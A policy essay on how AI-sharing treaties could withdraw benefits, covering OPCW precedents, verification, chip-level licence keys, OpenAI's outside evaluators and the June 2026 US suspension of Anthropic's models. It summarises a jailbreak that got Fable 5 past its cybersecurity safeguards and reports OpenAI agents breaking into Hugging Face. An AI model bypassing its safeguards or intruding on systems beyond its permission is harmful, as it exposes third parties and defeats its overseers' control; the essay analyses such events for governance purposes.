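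Treaty bodies can also be slow to restore rights. As OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) recalls, Syria was to remain suspended until the Director-General reported that it had completed required measures. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell, the Conference took up reinstatement in November 2025. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, the Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, on a draft submitted by Qatar. DW reported that the Council acted by consensus and cited a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall. That is a looser test than completing a list of measures. A recipient of AI benefits would want to know before signing which test it would face, because five years without access could outlast both the government that broke the treaty and the useful life of every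 chip the country owned.

The penalty was also easy to carry out. According to Diplomat Magazine, Syria lost its votes in the Conference and the Council, its right to stand for election to the Council, and its right to hold office in either. The OPCW controlled all of these and could remove them on its own, whereas a treaty body would need the provider to cut off access to an AI model.

### A draft AI treaty with two vetoes

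Some proposals for an AI treaty body drop the majority voting that made the Syrian decision possible. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Only parties to the treaty could own or operate AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised, and they suggest offering access to AI infrastructure as an incentive to join.

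An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. It would take positive decisions only by consensus, but either member could veto a decision by the technical body. The Council could also dismiss that body's head. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no AI treaty would work without both countries and that a small council can change the rules more quickly than a large one.

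The technical body would collect declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, and would have to pass all of it to the US and Chinese governments. Each government would then assess compliance for itself, with help from its own intelligence services. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve in writing any training run above the lower limit.

For an ordinary member, this looks more like being judged by two providers than by a treaty body. Suppose that Brazil joined and the United States accused it of hiding a data centre. Both Council members, the United States and China, must agree to a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site. If China wanted good relations with Brazil, it could refuse, and Brazil would escape inspection whether or not it had cheated. If both countries wanted to weaken Brazil, it would have no vote to defend itself, although the Council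 may invite selected members to join its discussions.

The rule is weakest when the accused is the United States or China, because an inspection in either country would need that country's consent. The draft also commits parties to a dispute settlement process meant to minimise unnecessary "Protective Actions", which suggests that some such actions remain possible when the process fails. If the Council could not agree on a finding, a frustrated member would have more reason to act on its own assessment, which a treaty body is supposed to prevent.

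The Council bears only a slight resemblance to the IAEA's Board of Governors, on which Scher and colleagues say it is modelled. Each member of the Board has one vote, and a majority of those present and voting can find a state in non-compliance, so neither the accused state nor its closest ally can block the finding alone.

A rule called consensus minus one falls between the two systems: the country under assessment cannot block a decision, but any other member can. An IPS Journal commentary that calls for an international AI institution with an independent technical body cites the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, whose members use this rule to approve assessments of one another's record. The rule would help in a council of ten or twenty, though one loyal ally could still block a decision. In a council of two, either the United States or China could find the other in breach on its own, so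 the provider would again be the judge.

### Large providers inside the council

Any workable treaty body will probably have to give the main providers a special place, because they can make its decisions worthless by staying out. The IAEA's founders faced the same problem. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology to sit on the next one, along with the most advanced member of any region the ten leave out. The General Conference elects another 22 members, who serve two years and then normally have to step down. A leading nuclear state can therefore expect to sit on the Board permanently, though with only one vote.

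An AI council built this way would always include the United States and China, but they would need to persuade other governments. Supporters regard the guaranteed seats as a fair concession in return for the providers' cooperation. Critics will point out that a provider's influence extends beyond its own vote. A government that supplies chips to half the council can pressure those members before a meeting, and some of the states that abstained on Syria may have been thinking of their relations with Russia or the West. If the provider's threats decide the vote, the recipient is still subject to the provider's power, which now has the council's approval.

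Secret ballots might help, but they would remove the public reasons that make a council attractive. A better protection would reduce the provider's control over who receives the benefit, as the IAEA's Statute does for nuclear material. Members may offer material to a common pool. The Agency can then require the supplier to deliver it to another member, and the supplier has no right to choose the project in which it will be used. Providers could likewise commit a fixed amount of cloud computing to a pool that the treaty body allocated. A provider could then withhold service from a recipient it disliked only by breaking its commitment to everyone. However, offers under the Statute are voluntary, and a government that wants leverage over recipients has a reason to supply them directly.

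Providers can also threaten to leave. The Statute lets a member withdraw by written notice, but the member remains bound by contracts it has already made for Agency projects. An AI treaty could copy that clause, so that a provider that withdrew after losing a vote would still owe recipients what it had promised. The provider might still not deliver, as disputes over trade rulings show.

### What governments proposed in 2026

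On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published an appeal that 22 political leaders had endorsed. In President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross agreed levels of capability. They also ask for stronger oversight that does not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. The endorsers include leaders from Kenya, Kazakhstan, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all of which could receive benefits under a benefit-sharing agreement. More than 30 political leaders have now backed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

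Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, would personally like a body similar to the IAEA within the UN. He has left its form open because some governments are wary of the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, wants more work through the G7 and G20, two smaller groups of large economies. The choice matters for revocation because countries that receive advanced AI would hold most of the votes in a UN body, while rich countries, several of which help to supply it, would hold them in the G7.

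Singapore took up the idea six days later. Balakrishnan proposed that states consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, and perhaps an institution that combined the technical standard-setting of the International Telecommunication Union with the verification work of the IAEA. He told reporters afterwards that it was too early to say whether a convention was necessary.

The appeal contains no voting rule and no procedure for withdrawing a benefit, and CNA's account of the Singapore proposal mentions neither. Both would create a place to discuss a breach before anyone had settled who could declare one. This may be deliberate, because states can agree more easily to explore verification than to accept a body that could cut off their computing power, though the IAEA shows that a treaty can combine verification with the power to withdraw benefits.

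The main providers are also missing. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* noted that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed the appeal when it appeared. Without them, a treaty body could investigate a breach and publish its findings, but it would have few chips or frontier models to withhold.

The members of a treaty body would still have some influence over the companies that build frontier models, because they control access to their markets. PYMNTS summarises an argument by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union could make access to their combined markets depend on safety tests and independent audits. A company that feared losing those markets might agree to let a treaty body decide when it could cut off a recipient, although its own government could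 still order it to stop supplying that recipient.

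## The case for an independent verifier

Governments that vote in blocs do less damage to a decision if someone else establishes the facts. An independent verifier would inspect data centres, read chip and cloud records, and report how much computing a recipient had used. It could leave the decision to a treaty body or the provider, or the treaty could make its finding end the benefit automatically.

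### Facts only, or an automatic cut-off

Governments will probably find it easier to accept a verifier that only reports facts, because they keep the final say. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers who should decide when an agreement relaxes its limits on AI training. Governments may weigh the risks differently from experts, and Finke thinks they would be less likely to join if a council of experts could overrule them. Finke recommends that a new organisation propose the conditions for relaxing the limits, which the parties then accept or reject. A government that won't let experts make that decision is unlikely to let them switch off its computing power.

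Reporting only the facts also protects the verifier. An inspector who reports a count of operations need not ask whether a cut-off would close hospitals or start a trade dispute. If her count directly triggered the cut-off, the provider and the recipient would have more reason to pressure her. The drawback is that council members can receive a damning report and do nothing.

If the cut-off is automatic, the recipient's friends cannot block it by withholding their votes, and the provider cannot overlook a breach in return for a favour. Suppose the verifier catches 95 per cent of cheaters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant recipients. In the invented case used above, where a recipient loses 100 if it is cut off, complying would reduce its expected loss from 95 to 5. The incentive to comply would therefore be 90, compared with 80 when the provider decides and 40 when the slow council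 does. The treaty would also have to bar the provider from stopping the benefit for other reasons, or recipients would again fear unrelated cut-offs.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider building the rules into AI chips. The hardware for this is not yet finished. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes it as a tamper-proof enclosure with an extra processor that can verify or restrict how the chip is used. Such a chip would not run a training job above the limit, so nobody would need to find a breach or order a penalty.

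Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that these rules are hard to write, because the harm often lies in how people use the results of a computation. They also think an agreement between two rival blocs would probably be more stable if the chips only verified compliance. If one side broke the rules, the other could then drop its own limits at once. If the chips enforced the rules instead, a side that found a way around them could build up a lead while the chips still restricted the other.

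An automatic rule also leaves open anything that the verifier cannot count, such as a recipient turning inspectors away for a week. That might be more suspicious than slightly exceeding a compute limit. Suppose a recipient's logs show 1.02 × 10^24 operations against a limit of 10^24, and the inspectors' estimate could be wrong by 5 per cent. Under the Vienna Convention, whether a breach is "material" depends on how essential the violated provision is, not on how far the state exceeded the limit, so a country might lose its AI services over a trivial overshoot.

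Drafters could replace "material" with a figure, such as 20 per cent over the limit. But someone would still have to decide whether two runs a week apart count as one if the second starts from the first one's weights. A sensible treaty might make the cut-off automatic only for gross excesses, such as ten times the limit, and send everything else to a council.

### How often an accurate verifier would be wrong

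Suppose 40 states receive benefits and two of them cheat. A verifier that judges each state correctly 95 per cent of the time would flag, on average, 1.9 of the two cheaters and 1.9 of the 38 honest states. About half of the states it flags would therefore be honest, because honest states far outnumber cheaters.

A second check with the same error rates as the first can help a great deal, but how much it helps depends on the rule for combining their results and on whether both make the same mistakes.

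| Rule for a finding | Cheaters flagged (of 2) | Honest states flagged (of 38) | Findings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1.9 | 1.9 | 50% |
| Two independent checks must agree | 1.8 | 0.1 | 95% |
| Either of two independent checks is enough | 2.0 | 3.7 | 35% |
| Two checks must agree, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 1.8 | 0.95 | 66% |

Requiring two independent checks to agree lets nearly one cheater in ten escape, because a miss by either check clears the cheater, but it almost eliminates wrongful findings. The recipient in the earlier example wanted 90 per cent certainty before anyone cut off access, while the provider would act at 10 per cent. A single finding would satisfy only the provider, but two independent findings that agreed would satisfy both.

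The second check matters more over time. If the verifier reviewed every state once a year and its errors were independent from year to year, an honest state would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one wrongful finding within ten years. With two independent checks, the chance would be about 2.5 per cent.

The last row of the table is more realistic. Two teams may work from the same cloud records, so one mislabelled job can mislead both. They may follow a tip from the same intelligence service, or use the same formula to estimate computing from electricity use. The second team usually knows what the first concluded.

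An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how weak the evidence can be. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers then investigated, with a total of six days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than human researchers'. A second team that gave the same logs to the same agents would probably have repeated some of the same mistakes.

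Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways to make the checks on treaty chips more independent. The manufacturer of the extra processors would not be allowed to test them, and laboratories would be assigned batches at random. Two rival blocs could also each build a processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors and lock if their outputs differed. Other countries could then trust the device as long as they believed the two blocs were not colluding. This protects against a weakness planted by one bloc, but not against a mistake in the shared specification. An ordinary fault in either processor could also lock the device, causing a wrongful cut-off.

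### What OpenAI let its evaluators see

Checks are also less independent when the organisation under inspection controls the evidence. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine the company's safety work from inside. They will assess a company's safety, not a state's compliance with a treaty, but a treaty would also have to settle who picks the inspectors, what they may see and what they may publish.

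OpenAI chose the organisations. It must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A government would similarly want to screen inspectors to keep foreign spies out of its data centres, but it could use the same power to exclude the most capable inspectors.

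Starting in early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected safety evaluations and a large number of transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says this is not comparable to the "employee-like" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Mother Jones reports that Apollo will stay for four months, but that OpenAI can withhold information from it for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and will choose which employees Apollo may interview.

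Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

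Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI will see it before release and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. METR accepted tighter terms for an evaluation in June. OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of METR's post, which METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post.

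*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also asked in September for time to fix the problems evaluators found before they published them. Such a delay is reasonable for a software flaw, which attackers could exploit if they read about it before it was fixed. But a state under investigation could use the delay to finish a forbidden training run or delete its logs.

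Six companies have also promised auditors, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. At a meeting with US officials on 3 December 2026, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, CNA reported. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their own auditors, and CNA's report includes no rule on what an auditor may see or publish. Transluce's terms are at least public. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace.

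ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four evaluators as supporting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible but says the evaluators fall short of Altman's earlier pledge. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to admit credible outsiders.

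Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. A treaty should copy this safeguard by giving its verifier the same right to publish. The verifier could then report, for example, that a recipient had refused to hand over its March logs, and the council could decide what to infer from the refusal.

The verifier would need that right against the provider too, because much of the evidence about a recipient's cloud use would be on the provider's servers. A provider with OpenAI's control over access could hand over the records that incriminated a recipient and withhold those that cleared it.

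### Who could end the Syria investigation

A verifier with excellent access can still lose its mandate. In August 2015 the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN and the OPCW ran together, to identify who was carrying out chemical attacks in Syria. The vote was unanimous, according to UN News (2017), so both Russia and the United States supported it.

The investigators blamed opposing sides in the war. They found Syrian government forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Syrian state responsible for using sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. They also found that Islamic State had used chemical weapons at Marea and Um-Housh. Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* reports that Russia, Syria's ally, rejected the legitimacy of the findings and argued that the process needed substantial reform.

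The investigation could continue only if the Security Council renewed its mandate, and Russia alone could block the renewal. In October 2017, 11 of the Council's 15 members voted to extend it for a year, and Russia vetoed the extension. In November, Russia vetoed a second American draft, and the Council also rejected one from Bolivia.

Japan then proposed a 30-day extension, during which the UN Secretary-General would have submitted proposals on the investigators' structure and methods. Twelve members voted in favour and Russia blocked it, according to United Nations records. It is hard to explain Russia's vote only by a wish for better methods. The investigation ended on 17 November.

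UN News (2018) explained that the OPCW could still establish that someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. The organisation's head called this a "major gap", according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. An AI verifier with the same restriction might report that somebody had trained a forbidden model on rented computers in four countries, but nobody would lose a benefit because the verifier could not name the state responsible.

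In June 2018 eleven governments obtained a special session of the OPCW's member states, where no country has a veto. Britain proposed that the OPCW's own staff should identify the perpetrators. The proposal needed a two-thirds majority, according to Al-Bab's *Syria chemical attacks* (2018), and passed by 82 votes to 24. Opponents would have needed 42 votes to stop it. OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) shows that they also offered five amendments, and none won more than 23 votes. India, South Africa and the Philippines voted against the proposal, so opposition extended beyond Syria's closest allies.

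The members limited the staff's new task to fact-finding and gave them no power to punish anyone. OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) directed the staff to investigate attacks that the earlier body had not reported on, and to send their reports to the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General. The decision listed the Lataminah attacks among those still unsolved, and the OPCW's 2020 report on those attacks led to the vote that suspended Syria's rights.

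Syria continued to contest the findings of the body that Russia had closed. *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that Syria opposed any mention of them in the final document of a review conference later in 2018, and that the members failed to agree on a final document.

Whoever can refuse to renew a verifier's mandate has power over the verifier, even if its staff are impartial. Investigators who know that one government can end their work next year have a reason to be lenient with its allies, although the investigators in Syria evidently were not. An AI treaty could give its verifier a mandate that lasts until a large majority votes to end it, and set its budget several years ahead. However, members would then find it harder to replace a verifier whose methods really were poor.

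### Sharing the keys to AI chips

Some proposals divide control of the chips among several parties instead of relying on a single body. Finke describes a scenario in which the states in an agreement collectively hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt AI development by withholding its key. Finke treats this as the favourable case but assumes in the analysis that no such system exists.

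Each holder has a secret cryptographic key for signing licences, and the manufacturer builds the matching public keys into the chip's extra processor. Under a threshold rule, the processor accepts a licence only if it has valid signatures from at least k of the n holders. The licence expires after a set period, and without a new one the chip slows down or stops. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes both this kind of continuing approval and a version in which several parties must sign before a large training run can begin. Either would work on chips already in the recipient's data centres, which a provider cannot otherwise stop.

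If a licence needs signatures from k of n holders, any n − k + 1 of them can stop the chip by refusing to sign. In an invented example, five holders judge the evidence independently. Each wrongly refuses to sign for an honest recipient 10 per cent of the time, and wrongly signs for a cheater just as often.

| Signatures needed (k of 5) | Refusals that stop the chip | Wrongful cut-offs | Missed breaches |
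|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 1 | 41% | 0.001% |

States therefore have to decide which error to tolerate when they choose k. Those that feared wrongful cut-offs more than cheating might set k at two and accept that about one breach in twelve would go unpunished.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, which is the rule in the first row of the table. A state would then lose its chips only if all of those governments refused to sign, which is strong protection against coercion. But the figures in the table are for impartial holders. Suppose one of the five is an ally that always signs for the recipient and another is a rival that never does. The ally can keep any cheater supplied if one signature is enough, and the rival can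 cut off any honest state if all five are needed. With a threshold of three, the ally's signature leaves two to be collected from the remaining three holders, so they decide by majority, and each kind of error occurs about 3 per cent of the time.

Holders can also use their keys to extract concessions. Aarne and Petrie discuss this danger for updates to the chips' rules, which would expire unless enough governments renewed them. If renewal needed two of three blocs, two of them could threaten to let everyone's chips lapse unless the third met their demands. Smaller states might have little say, though Aarne and Petrie suggest that they could share a key. Recipients of AI benefits could also share one.

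A possible remedy is a minimum set of uses that no one could switch off, such as running small computing clusters or models that the authorities had approved as safe. A hospital could then keep its diagnostic model during a dispute, and a wrongful cut-off would do less harm. Aarne and Petrie expect such a guarantee to be technically very difficult in early versions.

The keys also depend on the security of the hardware that checks them, and the recipient has the chips in its own buildings, where it can try to bypass the check. Aarne and Petrie expect inspections would still be necessary. To catch tampering at the factory, they suggest extensively testing a random one in every thousand finished devices. That would give a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000, but only about a 10 per cent chance with a batch of 100.

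Shared keys cover only the chips that contain the lock, so a provider could still withhold other benefits by refusing to sell the next shipment or by shutting down a hosted model. Even if five governments had to act together to stop a recipient's chips, one government's order could still end the recipient's access to the model.

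## The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models and the fear of coercion

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, the company disabled both models for every customer that evening. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

The US government objected to a weakness in Anthropic's own product and did not accuse any recipient state of breaking a commitment. Foreign customers still lost the service, and European politicians saw that an American government could cut them off deliberately.

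### From Amazon's warning to the order

Mythos models are unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Anthropic first shared a Mythos model in April with a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that it was too risky to distribute more widely. Fable 5, which the company released to the public in June, had safeguards that passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to invited organisations.

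Officials were already uneasy about who had access to Mythos. Two of them, speaking anonymously in The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, said the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access, then learned that about 50 more had received it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly ended that company's access, and a person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the company's name. Officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency wanted export controls, but others thought that was too drastic.

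The South Korean company comes closest in this episode to being a recipient that lost a benefit through its own conduct. But the officials suspected a company, not a state, and the report does not suggest that the company had broken any agreement.

The immediate cause was a warning from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* relays an account by Politico. The administration had asked Amazon for feedback, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive told officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined three calls and argued that the officials had misunderstood the problem. The two sides disagree about how quickly he came to the phone. Officials said they were told that he was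 at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false".

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. A senior White House official anonymously told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" and that the administration had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. If that is right, the company had hours of warning that the government was unhappy, while its customers had none.

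### A licence rule for an online service

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Bloomberg News saw a copy, and Business Standard published its report as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. They would last "until further notice". The letter set out how Anthropic could apply for licences, so it did not strictly ban foreign use, but the same department would decide the applications.

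The law firm Mayer Brown examined the legal basis in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq. Lutnick relied on two powers. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second allows the department to require a licence when exports carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for using the second power, but it calls the use of these powers to cover every foreign person, regardless of country, "without precedent".

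The letter also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the opposite view of cloud software, and a bill now before Congress would give it power over remote access. A foreign ministry that read those opinions before building a service on Fable 5 could reasonably have concluded that American export law did not apply to its account. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that it is still unclear what is being exported: the model's weights, each answer it produces, or the capability itself.

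The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. An order against one country that violates a treaty need not affect everyone, because companies already block whole countries by location.

A narrower order could be bypassed through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for customers, warns that sales platforms and coding tools may send requests to a restricted model automatically. A ministry in the violating state might lose its own account but still reach the model through a foreign supplier's software. To enforce the cut-off, the provider would need the cooperation of many companies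 that had never signed the treaty.

### What evidence the government shared

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence, but the company had a product to defend. Anthropic wrote that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. After reviewing a report that it believed lay behind the order, Anthropic concluded that other public models could do the same things and that defenders used them for this every day. It admitted that no company can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak.

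More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter making a point similar to Anthropic's, according to the Atlantic Council. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the technique was not unique to Fable 5, though the tests it cites were Anthropic's own.

Officials said much less in public. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix "the safety issue" and that Fable would soon return to general release (InfoQ, 2026). In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem. The Atlantic Council notes that nobody publicly disclosed a specific threat. The government may have had good reason to keep the details secret, since publishing a working jailbreak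 would help attackers, but it could still have published a short finding naming the type of harm it feared.

Hoefer points out that nobody outside the government knows what test it applied. Officials might have asked whether Fable 5 added to what an adversary could already do with other models, which is the question Anthropic's defence addresses. Or they might have asked only whether the model had a dangerous ability, in which case the existence of similar models is no defence. Hoefer gives the second test more credit than its critics do, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. That test is also easier to apply, since officials need not track every rival model.

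An AI benefit agreement that let a provider suspend supply for safety reasons would have to settle this. Nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call sensitive, so under the broader test a provider could invoke the exception almost whenever it liked, and the treaty's rules on proving a breach would protect nobody. The narrower test would give a recipient a specific claim to contest, and an independent verifier could help by comparing the model with others on the market.

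### Nobody to appeal to

Anthropic could have applied for a licence or sued, but it negotiated. Its technical staff met Commerce officials on the Monday after the order, and Tom Brown, a co-founder, later met Lutnick. The Atlantic Council complains that the outcome took nineteen days of private talks and left no guidance for the next company.

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology firm and Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington on 23 June to set the order aside (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later.

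A foreign government would have been in a weaker position than either company. Its contract would have been with Anthropic, which was obeying American law, and it had no treaty under which to complain to Washington. Before it could lawfully take countermeasures, it would have had to show that the United States owed it the service.

### Conditions for getting the models back

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which Anthropic described as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter also allowed foreign employees of Anthropic and of these partners to use the model. It did not mention any change for Fable 5.

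Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

The Atlantic Council adds that Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American organisations. Lutnick also warned that he could reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

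Foreign customers had no part in this agreement, yet their access now depends on it. A hospital in Lyon could lose Fable 5 because a company in San Francisco failed to report an attack. Negotiators of a benefit-sharing treaty could easily miss this risk because they would be thinking about breaches by the recipient. They could require the provider to supply a substitute whenever it withdraws a model for reasons unrelated to the recipient. That would have been possible in June, since Anthropic's other models stayed online.

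### Safety measure or part of a feud?

In *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Reiners (2026) argues that the US administration had only one tool available and ordered the shutdown as a kneejerk response to an alleged jailbreak. Reiners doubts that coercion was the aim, because a government that wanted to bully its allies would have better ways to do it than ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving customers.

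Much of the evidence fits this reading. Officials first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily. The shutdown affected American customers as much as foreign ones, and it ended in return for promises about security. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model, so it did not single out a company it disliked. The OpenAI case is weaker evidence, however, because the company announced its limited launch two weeks after the order against Anthropic, when sparing a rival would have looked like favouritism.

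The government had other options. Lutnick could have written a letter about particular countries, as the military-intelligence rule seems to expect. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish a control that sets the same technical thresholds for every developer, although that would take longer. Export controls may well have been the only way to force Anthropic to act the same day, but officials have not shown publicly that the problem was that urgent.

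The less charitable reading starts with Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. The military wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

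The judge found little support for the claim of a security risk. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the military on the ground that it was essential to national security. The judge did not think someone who genuinely feared sabotage would have proposed this.

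That ruling does not cover the June order, which came from a different department under a different law and followed a report of an actual weakness. But it establishes that the same administration had presented a punishment as a security measure less than four months earlier. There is also some direct evidence of a connection. According to officials quoted in The Spokesman-Review, the Defense Department was among those pushing for export controls, and the dispute united officials who had previously fought one another over Mythos. However, the judge noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive areas, which is hard to reconcile with a simple vendetta.

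The Center for American Progress' highly critical *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that another administration might have done the same in June. But it argues that the Trump administration's record of retaliation leaves little reason to give it the benefit of the doubt.

The most plausible account combines the two. Amazon's warning explains why the government acted when it did, and months of distrust help explain why it gave Anthropic hours instead of days. The public cannot test this, because it has seen neither Amazon's findings nor the government's assessment of them. Hoefer mentions another report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That report had a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue. If the report were true, the order would look more like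 ordinary export control and less like an overreaction to a bug.

### What Europe asked for and what it got

G7 leaders met in France within days of the order, and the United States and Europe discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Reiners reports no result from the talks and says American controls on frontier models have only tightened since.

European lawmakers soon called Washington's power a "kill switch". France's Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a council on AI and digital policy, described the June suspension as the moment when a much-discussed threat became real. But it still thought a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services, such as office software and cloud hosting, was unlikely.

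The European Union had a chance to ask for protection almost immediately, when it joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, in late June. France had objected until the EU received informal guarantees that membership would not oblige it to copy American export controls on chips, for instance by restricting exports of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior official for digital policy, went to Washington to sign. According to Reiners, Viola first asked for a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and models, but did not receive even an informal one.

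The two outcomes show that Washington would accept some European freedom over what Europe sells but would not limit its own freedom over what America sells. The EU also signed before it had a satisfactory answer, which left it with less bargaining power afterwards. A state joining an AI benefit agreement would do better to secure a legal obligation to supply before it signs.

No state is publicly known to have obtained a binding assurance since then. The promise of continued chip supplies to the United Arab Emirates comes closest, but no law enforces it. In October, Reiners was still urging Washington to guarantee Europe's access.

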